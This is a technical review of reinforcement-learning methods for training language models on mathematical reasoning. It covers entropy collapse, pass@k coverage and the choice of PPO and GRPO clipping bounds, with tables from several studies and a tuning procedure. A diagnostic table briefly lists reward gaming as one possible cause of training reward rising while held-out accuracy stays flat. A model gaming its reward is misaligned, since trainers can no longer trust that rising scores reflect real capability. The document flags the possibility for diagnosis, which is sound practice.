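*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses two substitutes that take less compute. They are the number of different final answers and the branching factor, which is the number of tokens that together make up the top 95% of probability at a position. The paper compares three models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of it trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and that version after added reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training reduced the variety of answers, reinforcement learning much more so. Training on worked solutions raised the branching factor, but the model with added reinforcement learning had a branching factor no higher than the base model's.

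Both substitutes are easy to misread. Most mathematics problems have one correct answer, so a model that gives fewer different answers is often just making fewer different mistakes. A high branching factor may come from choices between synonyms rather than between different lines of reasoning.

### Does training widen or narrow what a model can solve?

Pass@k measures coverage directly. It is central to a dispute that began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by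 about nine points at k = 128.

In a controlled experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others. Pass@1 here is averaged over many samples, so it is the same as mean@k. All figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
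| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, the policy's single-attempt accuracy on the test problems rose by three points, while its coverage fell by more than four points. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

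The team also raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent, until its entropy matched the base model's. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so a trainer cannot count on recovering the lost coverage by sampling more randomly after training.

The paper's summary overstates its results. After 150 steps, three of the six algorithms it compared were level with or slightly above the base model on the test problems at k = 256 (69.2% for PPO and RLOO, 69.7% for Reinforce++). These differences don't show narrowing, and they are too small to show widening.

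The main reply came from Liu and colleagues, who argued in ProRL (2025) that the studies finding a narrower range had stopped after a few hundred steps, too soon for new abilities to develop, and that much longer runs do reach new solutions. They kept such runs going by periodically resetting the reference policy and the optimiser. Their objection applies to the table above, which ends at step 450.

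Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, tried to reconcile the two sides by describing training as two stages. Their toy policy has three actions: a good one that is already common, a better one that is rare, and a worthless one. In the first stage, the good action gains probability from the worthless one, while the better action's probability hardly changes. Once the worthless action has nearly disappeared, the good action's reward is below average, and probability shifts towards the better action each time the policy samples it. Training would therefore show narrowing if it stopped in the first stage and widening if it continued into the second.

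The argument applies when the rare action has a higher average reward across its possible continuations. A verifier gives every correct answer the same reward, but one approach can still lead to correct answers more often than another. If the common approach succeeds 60% of the time and the rare one 90%, the rare one eventually has a positive advantage. If both always succeed, as in the three-token example, the second stage never begins. Longer training may therefore recover a better approach, but it does not preserve an equally good one that a harder problem might need.

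Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary GRPO and with a version that used only negative advantages. At k = 256 on the 2025 AIME, the base model and ordinary GRPO both solved 46.7% of the questions and the negative-only version solved 66.7%, a difference of six questions. On the 2024 AIME, ordinary GRPO solved 73.3% and the base model 66.7%. These results come from finished models, so they do not show a run passing from one stage to the other.

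### What the 2026 studies add

A change in pass@k is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many problems the policy has learned to solve and how many it has lost the ability to solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse* tracked 976 held-out problems individually, with 256 samples for each. The base model failed on 265 of them. After two passes over the training data, the policy solved 70 of those 265 at least once, but by the twentieth pass it solved only 38 and had lost 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

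Many of these changes could be luck. If a problem's success rate has not changed and two evaluations produce one success in total, there is a 50% chance that it falls in the later one. With five successes, the chance that all of them fall in the later evaluation is 3%. Only 3 of the 38 gains had five or more successes, compared with 32 of the 152 losses. The changes that are unlikely to be luck are therefore far fewer than the total, but a larger share of them are losses.

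Gains also came early and losses accumulated later, the reverse of the order in the two-stage account. But this was a single run of 140 steps, so it does not rule out a recovery in a much longer run.

The paper attributes the losses to updates on problems that the policy can already solve. A problem with one success in eight rollouts has an estimated success rate of 12.5%, which gives a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. More training on it can make the answer more reliable but cannot add coverage, and it may sharpen the policy at the expense of other problems. Ordinary GRPO gets no signal from problems with no success in eight rollouts. When the team updated only on those problems, by penalising the failed attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

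Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by only 0.5 points across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their method raised it by 9.8 points over the base models, but it first trained each model on a few worked solutions from a teacher to problems at or beyond the model's limit. The gain therefore shows that reinforcement learning can build on solutions supplied from outside, but not that it can discover them.

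Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that losses concentrate on problems the base model solves less than 10% of the time but can still solve given many samples. Training seldom samples a correct solution to such a problem, so other updates can erase it before it is reinforced. The explanation is plausible, but the paper's pass@1 and pass@256 for the base model and for average GRPO on the olympiad-level test match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, so they should not count as an independent replication.

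Some apparent gains in reasoning are gains in formatting. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when always choosing its most likely token, but got right after training. The base model solved each of them within 64 samples. Early training mostly taught the model to present answers in the format the checker required, but 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under a grader that ignored formatting. The longer training improved reasoning as measured by accuracy, but not by coverage.

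Together, these studies support a limited form of the original claim. Ordinary RLVR, run for up to a few hundred steps on small and mid-sized models, usually reduces coverage or leaves it about the same, though a few new problems become solvable. We don't yet know whether much longer training reverses the loss. That probably depends on whether the run keeps enough variety to benefit from the extra steps.

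### When pass@k misleads

Guessing can raise pass@k when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly would have a 23% chance of hitting a given answer at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Real guesses are less uniform and sometimes more accurate. *DAPO* rewrites every answer as an integer, which makes checking easier but doesn't prevent correct guesses.

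Pass@k is even less informative about exploration on multiple-choice tests. Yao and colleagues report that pass@256 on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, was 100% for the base model and 90.6% after GRPO. But 256 blind guesses per question would also score about 100%. The drop may mean only that the trained model repeats the same wrong option where the base model varied its guesses.

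Yue and colleagues checked for guessing in two ways. They removed AIME questions that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18 of 30, and the base model still overtook the trained one. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems each model solved. Five of the six AIME problems they could judge clearly for the base model had at least one sound derivation, compared with four of six for the trained model. These samples are tiny, but programming problems, where a guess rarely passes a full set of tests, showed the same pattern.

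Pass@k can also mislead when the test questions were in the pretraining data. A base model may recall a memorised answer once in a few hundred samples, and pass@k counts the problem as solved. If training then suppresses that recall, pass@k falls, and the drop can be mistaken for a loss of reasoning ability. Testing on problems published after the model's training data was collected avoids this. The 2025 AIME, for example, was held after the Qwen2.5 models were released, whereas the 2024 AIME had been public for months by then.

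The results also depend on the test and the grader. Qwen2.5-7B already reaches 96.2% on MATH500 at k = 256, which leaves little room to see a gain. A strict grader may also reject correct answers from a base model that has not learned the expected format, which makes the improvement in mean@k look larger than it is. When comparing checkpoints, the trainer should keep the prompts, temperature, length limit, number of samples and grader the same, and save the number of correct samples for each problem as well as the average.

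### Reading the measurements together

| Readings | What they suggest | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy falls, mean@k rises, pass@k holds | The policy is dropping errors or redundant wording | Entropy in correct and wrong rollouts separately |
| Entropy falls, mean@k rises or stalls, pass@k falls | Exploration collapse: hard problems are dropping out | Which problems were lost, and how often the base model solved them |
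| Entropy is near zero, mean@k is still good | Single answers are reliable, but further training has little variety to work with | Pass@k and the number of strategies |
| Entropy rises, mean@k falls | Probability is spreading to poor tokens | The text of the rollouts and their length |
| Few mixed groups, mostly all correct | The prompts have become too easy | Accuracy on held-out problems and on harder prompts |
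| Few mixed groups, mostly all wrong | The prompts are too hard, or the policy has deteriorated | The base model's success rate on the same prompts |
| Upper-bound clipping and entropy both fall | The policy may be too confident for its ratios to reach the bound | The share of tokens with probability above 0.83 |
| Training reward rises, held-out mean@k is flat | Overtraining on familiar problems, or reward gaming | An earlier checkpoint, and solutions that the verifier accepted |
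| Pass@k rises, but few new solutions have sound reasoning | Lucky guesses or better formatting | Problems with longer answers, and a more lenient grader |

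## Setting the clipping bounds

When exploration collapses, trainers often change the clipping bounds first, because they are only two numbers in a configuration file and changing them takes no extra compute. The usual symmetric bounds add to the fall in entropy, and moving them can slow or even reverse it. Entropy also collapses in runs that never clip, so clipping isn't the root cause. The upper and lower bounds affect entropy in opposite ways, and most of the evidence favours loosening the upper bound and leaving the lower one close to its default.

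### A higher upper bound

The best-known adjustment is Clip-Higher, from *DAPO*. *DAPO* argues for it by comparing two tokens from successful rollouts at the default ε of 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper bound at 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never limits how far its probability can rise. In the paper's first runs, the tokens that hit the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2. The upper bound therefore mainly restricts unlikely tokens in successful rollouts.

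The team raised ε_high to 0.28, so the rare token now keeps its gradient until its probability reaches 0.0128 instead of 0.012. This small difference compounds over batches. If the token's probability rose exactly to its bound ten times in a row, it would reach 0.062 under the old setting and 0.118 under the new one. Few real tokens climb so steadily, because a token gets a push only when the policy samples it and succeeds.

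The team left ε_low at 0.2. A larger value would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero, which would reduce the range of sampled responses.

After the change, entropy stopped collapsing and the samples became more varied. In later runs, a slow rise in entropy coincided with better performance, but very high entropy tended to come with gibberish and repetition.

The evidence on accuracy is thinner. It comes from a table in which each row adds one technique to all the previous ones:

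| Training set-up | AIME 2024, mean@32 (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 |
| + a gradual penalty for overlong responses | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token in the batch | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

A cumulative table like this shows that the full set of techniques works and how much each one added when the team introduced it. It doesn't show how much Clip-Higher contributes to the finished system, because measuring that would require retraining the system without it. The contribution could be much more than two points. Dynamic sampling needs groups with mixed outcomes, and a collapsed policy produces few of them, so part of the eight-point gain in the last row may depend on Clip-Higher. The contribution could also be less than two points if a later technique has some of the same effect.

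Two points on a 30-problem test also equal only 0.6 of a problem. Averaging over 32 attempts removes most of the random variation from sampling answers, but not the variation between training runs, and the table gives only one score per set-up. *DAPO* provides stronger evidence that a higher upper bound preserves entropy than that it raises accuracy.

### Why the two bounds pull in opposite directions

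*DAPO* explains the upper bound with an example. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) derive the effect of both bounds in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. They treat clipping as making the full update and then cancelling part of it. Clipping at the lower bound cancels a penalty, so the token ends up more likely than it would without clipping. The token ends up less likely when clipping occurs at the upper bound, because this cancels a reward. The effect on entropy depends on whether the token was already likely before the update.

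For the natural policy gradient, their result extends the covariance rule from earlier with two terms for clipping. At one position, and leaving out a factor for how often rollouts reach it,

change in entropy ≈ η × (reward term + lower-clip term − upper-clip term)

The reward term is the familiar −Cov(log π, A). Each clipping term is a sum over the tokens clipped at that bound, and each token contributes

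π × |A| × (−log π − H)

where H is the entropy at that position. The quantity −log π measures how surprising a token is, and entropy is the average surprise. The bracket is therefore positive for tokens that are more surprising than average and negative for the rest.

In the three-token example, entropy was 0.358. For the rare token at 0.01, the bracket is 4.61 − 0.36 = +4.25, so cancelling its reward lowers entropy. For the common token at 0.90, the bracket is 0.11 − 0.36 = −0.25, so cancelling its reward would raise entropy slightly, but this never happens because the token can't reach an upper bound of 1.2. For the wrong token at 0.09, the bracket is +2.05, so cancelling its penalty raises entropy. The lower clip therefore preserves variety by protecting tokens in failed rollouts, whether they are bad or useful.

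If nearly all clipped tokens are unlikely, both clipping terms are positive sums, so the lower clip raises entropy and the upper clip lowers it. To prove that clipped tokens are unlikely, Park and colleagues assume that one token holds most of the probability at each position. That token's probability is too high to rise by 20%, and it is unlikely to fall by 20% in one small step because the gradient from sampling a near-certain token is tiny. The tokens that reach a bound are therefore the other, less likely ones.

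Language models often satisfy this assumption. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. The figure for Llama3-70B-Instruct was 66% on the same kind of grade-school problems.

The formal proof has stricter conditions, though. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the most likely token must have about 98.7% of the probability. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 99% at only 63% of positions. The proof therefore does not cover a large minority of positions, including the forks where a different token would start a different line of reasoning. These forks matter most for exploration, so the evidence for the two opposite effects has to come from experiments.

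The formula also predicts that clipping will have no effect on a uniform distribution, where every token is as surprising as the average. To test this, the team trained a randomly initialized 1.5-billion-parameter model with random rewards, and its entropy varied by less than 0.0001 over the whole run. This is only weak support, because such a model barely learns. At the default bounds its ratios almost never left the interval, and the team had to tighten ε to 0.02 to get any clipping.

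### Testing one clip at a time

The derivation, like the covariance rule, leaves out shared network weights and the optimiser. Training usually uses AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients. Park and colleagues tested whether the directions still hold with shared weights and an optimiser by making four copies of the same training state.

They took checkpoints of Qwen2.5-3B from steps 120, 240 and 360 of three runs, with two stored batches for each checkpoint. Every test began with one ordinary update, which clipping cannot affect. They then copied the model, the optimiser's running averages, the data order and the random seed, and made the second update in four ways. Finally, they measured the entropy of all four models on the same text, about 397,000 tokens in total. The table gives the average difference from the update without clipping, in thousandths:

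| | Upper clip off | Upper clip on |
|---|---|---|
| Lower clip off | 0 | −1.57 |
| Lower clip on | +0.54 | −0.94 |

As predicted, the upper clip lowered entropy and the lower clip raised it, whether or not the other clip was on. The upper clip had between two and three times the effect of the lower one, so using both together lowers entropy. The differences are small, but they can add up over the thousands of updates in a full run.

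This test isolates the cause well but does not measure performance. To measure it, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on *DAPO*'s mathematics problems with three settings, running each three times. The scores below are averages over the checkpoints at steps 190, 200 and 210, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation across the three runs. The first two columns of scores are also averaged over four tests.

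| Setting | Pass@32, average | Mean@32, average | Pass@32, AIME 2024 | Pass@32, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clips, ε = 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 | 26.3 ± 4.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| No upper clip | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 | 38.2 ± 2.5 | 85.7 ± 11.3 |
| No lower clip | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 24.9 ± 7.0 | 80.0 ± 14.4 |

Removing the upper clip raised average coverage by five points and left average accuracy about the same. With three runs per setting, the standard error of the coverage gain is about 2.2 points, so the gain is probably real, and it is clearest on AIME 2024. Removing the lower clip seems to have hurt both measures, but the 3.3-point drop in coverage is barely larger than its standard error of 3.1 points.

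On MATH500, removing either clip made the results much less repeatable, even where the average looks acceptable. With both clips on, the standard deviation was 1.2. In another setting it was 11.3 over three runs, which means the best and worst runs were about 20 points apart. This is a reason to raise the upper bound moderately, as *DAPO* did, rather than remove it.

A second experiment tested moderate values by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on grade-school word problems with 15 combinations of bounds, using 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3 for ε_high and five values from 0.1 to 0.3 for ε_low. Combinations that left more entropy also tended to give higher pass@32, while mean@32 had no clear relationship with entropy. Entropy changed gradually across most of the grid, but at ε_low = 0.1 it exploded for all three values of ε_high, which never happened at 0.15. A tight lower bound cancels most penalties, including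 those for bad tokens, so it is plausible that poor tokens accumulate faster than training can remove them. The threshold will differ between models, and when tuning ε_low, a small step can have a far greater effect than the previous step of the same size.

Changing the clipping bounds removes only one cause of falling entropy, because the reward also affects entropy and its effect can outweigh that of the clips. With real rewards, the 3-billion-parameter model's entropy still fell after the team removed the upper clip.

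### Names that are easy to confuse

The term "clip-high" in Park and colleagues' title refers to the event of clipping a token at the upper bound, which lowers entropy. *DAPO*'s "Clip-Higher" means raising that bound so that the event happens less often, which raises entropy. The two names differ by two letters and stand for opposite effects. The lower side has a similar trap, because a larger ε_low gives a lower bound. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* adds three more names:

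| Name | Meaning | Effect on entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Clip-high | Clipping a rewarded token at the upper bound | Lowers it |
| Clip-low | Clipping a penalised token at the lower bound | Raises it |
| Clip-Higher | Moving the upper bound from 1.2 to 1.28 | Raises it |
| Clip-Lower | Moving the lower bound from 0.8 to 0.72 | Lowers it |
| Clip-Tighter | Moving the lower bound from 0.8 to 0.88 | Raises it |
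| Clip-Free | Removing both bounds | Usually raises it |

When reading a paper or a configuration file, it is safest to ignore the names and write out the two bounds as numbers.

The study compared these variants by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four updates per batch. The table gives the average scores on five mathematics tests and the entropy at the end of training. Entropy before training was about 0.37.

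| Setting | Bounds | Mean@64 | Pass@64 | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.8 to 1.2 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 0.018 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.8 to 1.28 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 0.539 |
| Clip-Lower | 0.72 to 1.2 | 43.9 | 67.8 | 0.016 |
| Clip-Tighter | 0.88 to 1.2 | 42.2 | 69.4 | 0.047 |
| Clip-Free | none | 45.0 | 72.0 | 0.067 |
| Default, one update per batch | no effect | 44.1 | 74.4 | 0.118 |

The entropies agree with Park and colleagues in every case. Clip-Free's lower entropy than Clip-Higher's also fits, because Clip-Free also removes the lower clip, which would have kept entropy up.

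Clip-Higher improved coverage by 2.5 points and reduced average accuracy by one point. Each setting had a single run, but the coverage gain is unlikely to be only luck in sampling because it came from tests other than the small AIME ones, including 17 more problems solved in MATH500 and 23 more in Minerva. On AIME, the default run solved one more problem than Clip-Higher in each year. On programming problems, which were not part of the training data, Clip-Higher's mean@64 was 5.9%, compared with 12.4% for the default.

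Clip-Tighter more than doubled the final entropy, as intended, but accuracy and coverage both fell below the default. Raising entropy by cancelling penalties is evidently not equivalent to raising it by letting rewarded tokens become more likely. An unlikely token that is rewarded has at least appeared in a correct solution, while a penalised one has appeared in a wrong solution. Two runs can therefore reach the same entropy through tokens of very different value.

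The run with one update per batch (last row) kept slightly more coverage than Clip-Higher and had about the same accuracy, without relying on the clipping bounds. *Revisiting Entropy* also found that extra updates on the same batch amplify the bounds' effect on entropy, which fell faster at the default bounds and rose faster with Clip-Higher. A value of ε_high that suits one number of updates per batch may therefore be wrong for another.

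This may partly explain why a clipping bound of 0.28 doesn't have the same effect in every run. In *DAPO*'s run, entropy rose slowly, while in the 7-billion-parameter model above it rose well past its starting value. The two runs also differed in model size, response length and other settings, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

Clip-Free did not destabilise training, and the study concludes that removing clipping is safe when the number of updates is small. This result covers only four updates on one model, so removing clipping may not be safe with sixteen updates or in systems that train on much older rollouts.

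### Bounds that adjust themselves

*BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studies training on old rollouts. Systems that reuse batches, or pause long responses and resume them later, train on text from several outdated policies. In tests with GRPO, older data led to more clipping, a steeper fall in entropy and sometimes a sudden breakdown.

They first adjusted each bound by hand while training a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Raising the upper bound improved performance and countered the fall in entropy, though entropy then rose quickly. Loosening the lower bound hurt performance and made entropy fall faster. These results agree with the other studies and extend the pattern to a model that already wrote long chains of reasoning.

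Xi and colleagues trace part of the instability to an imbalance between rewards and penalties. The model writes longer responses to hard questions and fails them more often, so most tokens in a batch have negative advantages. These tokens dominate the update, and penalties on very unlikely tokens can produce extremely large gradients. Raising only the upper bound lets more of the rewarded tokens contribute but does not limit the penalties.

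Their method, BAPO, therefore chooses both bounds anew for each update. It works as follows:

1. Start with a lower bound of 0.6 and an upper bound of 1.2.
2. Compute what share of the policy-gradient loss comes from tokens with positive advantages.
3. If the share is below 40%, raise the upper bound by 0.05 and check again, up to a limit of 3.0.
4. If the upper bound has reached its limit and the share is still too low, raise the lower bound in steps of 0.02, up to 0.9.
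5. Make the update with the resulting bounds.

A batch with enough successful tokens keeps the starting bounds, which allow larger penalties than the default and so tend to lower entropy. A batch dominated by failures gets a higher upper bound and, if necessary, a tighter lower bound. Both changes tend to raise entropy. The rule adjusts the bounds based on the balance of the loss and does not use entropy, unlike controllers with an entropy target.

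The gains over GRPO were modest. They are mean scores over 16 attempts, in percent:

| Model | Test | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | BAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | AIME 2024 | 66.9 | 69.2 | 70.8 |
| 7B | AIME 2025 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 62.5 |
| 32B | AIME 2024 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 87.1 |
| 32B | AIME 2025 | 78.1 | 78.8 | 80.0 |

BAPO scored higher in all four comparisons, but by at most 3.3 points, or one AIME problem. Most of the high final scores came from the supervised training beforehand. In a separate comparison using data of several ages, BAPO also outperformed Clip-Higher, a more relevant baseline than plain GRPO.

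The paper presents BAPO as a way to avoid manual tuning, but the method replaces two bounds with seven settings: the target share, two limits for each bound and two step sizes. For a smaller model based on Llama, the team changed the target share to 45%, narrowed the range of the lower bound to 0.8–0.9 and cut the upper limit to 2.0. BAPO is worth considering for training on old rollouts, where a fixed pair of bounds has to suit very different batches. The extra settings are hard to justify when rollouts are fresh and updates are few.

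### Random rewards as a control

In an ordinary run, the reward and the update rule both change the policy, so their effects are hard to tell apart. To separate them, the trainer can replace the verifier with a random reward, which gives each rollout 1 or 0 regardless of its answer. The reward term in Park and colleagues' formula is then zero, so a steady trend in entropy must come mainly from the update rule.

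Park and colleagues ran this control on small models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. With symmetric bounds, entropy fell in all three. In the Qwen model, it also fell when they changed the coin toss probability to 30% or 70%, or drew the rewards from a bell curve. With only the lower clip, entropy rose instead. Clipping can thus make a policy more or less deterministic even when the rewards contain no information, depending on which clip has the larger effect.

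The effect on accuracy is much more controversial. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained models on random rewards and reported large gains on MATH500 for the Qwen-Math family, but not for several other families. Chen and colleagues recount the explanation from Shao's group, which uses the same arithmetic as the example in *DAPO*. A token with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1 before it reaches the upper bound, while a token with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Clipping would therefore favour answers that the model already preferred and bring out knowledge from pretraining. *DAPO* treats this imbalance as a cause of collapse, while Shao and colleagues treat it as a source of improvement. Both can be true, because concentrating on a preferred answer raises average accuracy whenever that answer is right.

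Two groups objected. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the Qwen-Math models had apparently seen many MATH500 problems in pretraining. On this account, random rewards mostly strengthen the recall of memorised solutions, which would explain why other model families gained little. Oertell and colleagues (2025) found in their experiments that training on random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. They attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

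Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) agree with part of each position. They split the clipped objective into the unclipped objective and a correction, and prove an upper bound on the correction's expected size that shrinks with the learning rate. They conclude that clipping lowers entropy but supplies no useful learning signal of its own, which makes sense because neither the coin toss nor the importance ratio contains information about whether an answer is correct. They also report gains from random rewards in the Llama and QwQ families, so contamination of Qwen-Math cannot be the whole explanation. They propose a model of how rewards that are misaligned with the truth can sometimes help.

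Chen and colleagues argue that lower entropy does not by itself improve performance, and the existing results favour this view. Park and colleagues suggest instead that lowering entropy may be the main effect of random rewards, and that this in turn changes reasoning. However, they found falling entropy in all three model families, while Shao and colleagues found gains mainly in one. If lower entropy were sufficient, the gains should have appeared more widely. It remains disputed whether models outside the Qwen-Math family improve, since Shao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues report different results.

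A trainer can set the clipping bounds without settling this dispute, because the two sides disagree about accuracy but agree on the direction in which the upper clip moves entropy. The dispute matters more for interpreting a successful run. If a model improves by ten points with a real verifier and by six with random rewards, not all of the ten-point gain can be attributed to the verifier. A short control run with random rewards on the same model is therefore useful, especially for Qwen models, and the test problems should be too recent for the model to have memorised.

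### A procedure for choosing the bounds

The experiments cover too few models to supply one correct pair of values, but they do suggest an order in which to try things.

1. **Count the updates per batch.** If there is only one, the bounds do nothing and any fall in entropy needs another remedy. If there are many, try fewer before adjusting the bounds. In *Revisiting Entropy*, going from four updates to one raised pass@64 by about three points and lowered mean@64 by less than one. The cost is that each batch of rollouts yields less training.

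2. **Run a baseline with ε = 0.2 on both sides.** A few hundred steps are usually enough, since entropy tends to fall most at the start. Besides the share of tokens clipped at each bound, log their average probability. If almost no rewarded tokens reach the upper bound even early in the run, raising it will have little effect.

3. **Measure the two clips on a saved checkpoint.** This is Park and colleagues' test with four copies. Make one shared update, then make the second with neither clip, with each one alone and with both. It takes only a few updates per checkpoint. If the upper clip barely changes entropy, the fall comes mainly from the rewards or the prompts.

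4. **Raise ε_high to 0.28 and keep ε_low at 0.2.** Start a new run from the original model, because a collapsed policy rarely reaches the upper bound and changing it late may achieve little.

5. **Judge the result by mean@k and pass@k on held-out problems.** Clip-Tighter showed that entropy can rise while both scores fall. Include a task outside the training data as well, because Clip-Higher did worse than the default on programming.

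6. **Adjust the upper bound in small steps.** If entropy still collapses and coverage falls, try an ε_high of 0.3 or slightly more. If entropy keeps climbing or the rollouts become incoherent, go back to 0.25. Lowering the upper bound is a better brake than loosening the lower one, which damaged performance in the experiments of Xi and colleagues and reduced coverage in those with Clip-Lower.

7. **Change ε_low last, if at all.** Reducing it from 0.2 to 0.17 or 0.15 may preserve some entropy, but it protects bad tokens too. Values near 0.1 risk an entropy explosion. A run that needs such a value probably has a problem that a single pair of bounds cannot solve, and bounds that vary with a token's probability may suit it better.

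8. **Repeat the final comparison with at least three seeds.** Look at the spread as well as the average. A setting that gains five points of coverage on average but occasionally loses 20 on one test may not be worth having, particularly if there is only enough compute for one full-length run.

The chosen bounds are specific to the training set-up. Changing the learning rate, the number of updates per batch or the age of the rollouts will change the spread of the ratios, so the same bounds will clip a different set of tokens. After any such change, the trainer should repeat at least the checkpoint test.

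## Scaling the clip to a token's probability

A fixed clipping bound limits every token to the same relative change in probability, so a rare token's probability can change very little in absolute terms. Raising the bound, as *DAPO* does, helps rare tokens only slightly and lets more of the common tokens rise to a probability of 1. A bound that depends on the token's probability could allow rare tokens larger changes without loosening the limit on common ones. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, derive such a bound from the KL divergence and call the method Riemannian Isometric Policy Optimization (RIPO).

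### Deriving the bound

PPO's predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization, limited the KL divergence between the sampling policy and the current one. PPO replaces that limit with a clip on the ratio, which takes less computation. Cai and colleagues work out what the original limit implies for a single token.

Let r be the importance ratio and π_old the token's probability under the sampling policy. The divergence at one position is

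KL = −Σ π_old × ln r

For small changes, ln r is approximately (r − 1) − (r − 1)²/2. The first part disappears from the sum, because π_old × (r − 1) is the change in a token's probability and all these changes add up to zero. What remains is

KL ≈ ½ Σ π_old × (r − 1)²

RIPO gives every token the same budget, so no token's term in this sum may exceed a constant. Solving for the ratio, and absorbing the factor of 2 into the constant δ, gives the rule:

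|r − 1| ≤ √(δ / π_old)

If one token is a hundred times rarer than another, the clip allows its probability a relative change ten times as large. Its largest absolute change is then a tenth of the more common token's, compared with a hundredth under a fixed bound.

The next table compares the rule at δ = 0.02 with ordinary clipping at ε = 0.2. "Own term" is the token's term in the approximate sum. "Exact KL" is the true divergence if the probabilities of all the other tokens change by the same factor.

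| Starting probability | Rule | Highest probability | Own term | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ordinary clipping | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | RIPO | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 0.8 | Ordinary clipping | 0.96 | 0.016 | 0.176 |
| 0.8 | RIPO | 0.93 | 0.010 | 0.083 |

RIPO equalises the sampled tokens' own terms, as intended, but not the exact divergences. The common token's largest step still changes the policy about 15 times as much as the rare token's. Under ordinary clipping the factor is about 1,000, so RIPO removes most of the imbalance. The remaining imbalance comes from the tokens the policy did not sample. When a token's probability rises from 0.8 to 0.93, the other tokens lose almost two thirds of their combined probability, and RIPO ignores their terms.

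Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) include those terms in *BandPO*. Under the same approximation, their bound is √(δ(1 − π_old)/π_old). The extra factor of √(1 − π_old) barely changes the permitted range for a rare token, but at a probability of 0.8 it cuts that range by more than half. The version they recommend solves for the exact KL limit numerically instead of using the approximation.

### Looser than it looks

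The example above uses δ = 0.02, but RIPO's main experiments use 0.05. At that value, even a near-certain token's probability can change by 22%, and every less likely token's can change by more. A token at 0.8 can rise by 25%, to 1. RIPO's default setting is therefore looser than ordinary clipping at every probability, although Cai and colleagues describe the method as restraining likely tokens. Its upper bound is tighter than Clip-Higher's only for tokens between about 0.64 and 0.8. RIPO's good results therefore can't come from restricting likely tokens more than GRPO does.

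The formula's lower bound is negative for any token rarer than δ. A ratio can't be negative, so the bound never takes effect, and penalties could push the token's probability arbitrarily close to zero. Only a separate minimum ratio of 0.5 in the training set-up protects such tokens. At the default δ, the formula gives less than 0.5 for every token with a probability below 0.2, so this minimum sets the lower bound for all of them. A token that falls to the minimum ten times in a row ends at about a thousandth of its original probability, compared with about a tenth under ordinary clipping. The published objective doesn't include the minimum, so a trainer who implements only the formula will miss it.

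### What the experiments found

Cai and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on *DAPO*'s mathematics problems for 300 steps. They made eight updates from each batch of 1,024 rollouts, with eight rollouts per prompt. The table gives each model's average accuracy, in percent, over seven mathematics contests with eight attempts per problem. GMPO clips a geometric mean of token ratios.

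| Model | Before training | GRPO | DAPO | GSPO | GMPO | DCPO | RIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 13.3 | 13.9 | 14.8 | 15.4 |
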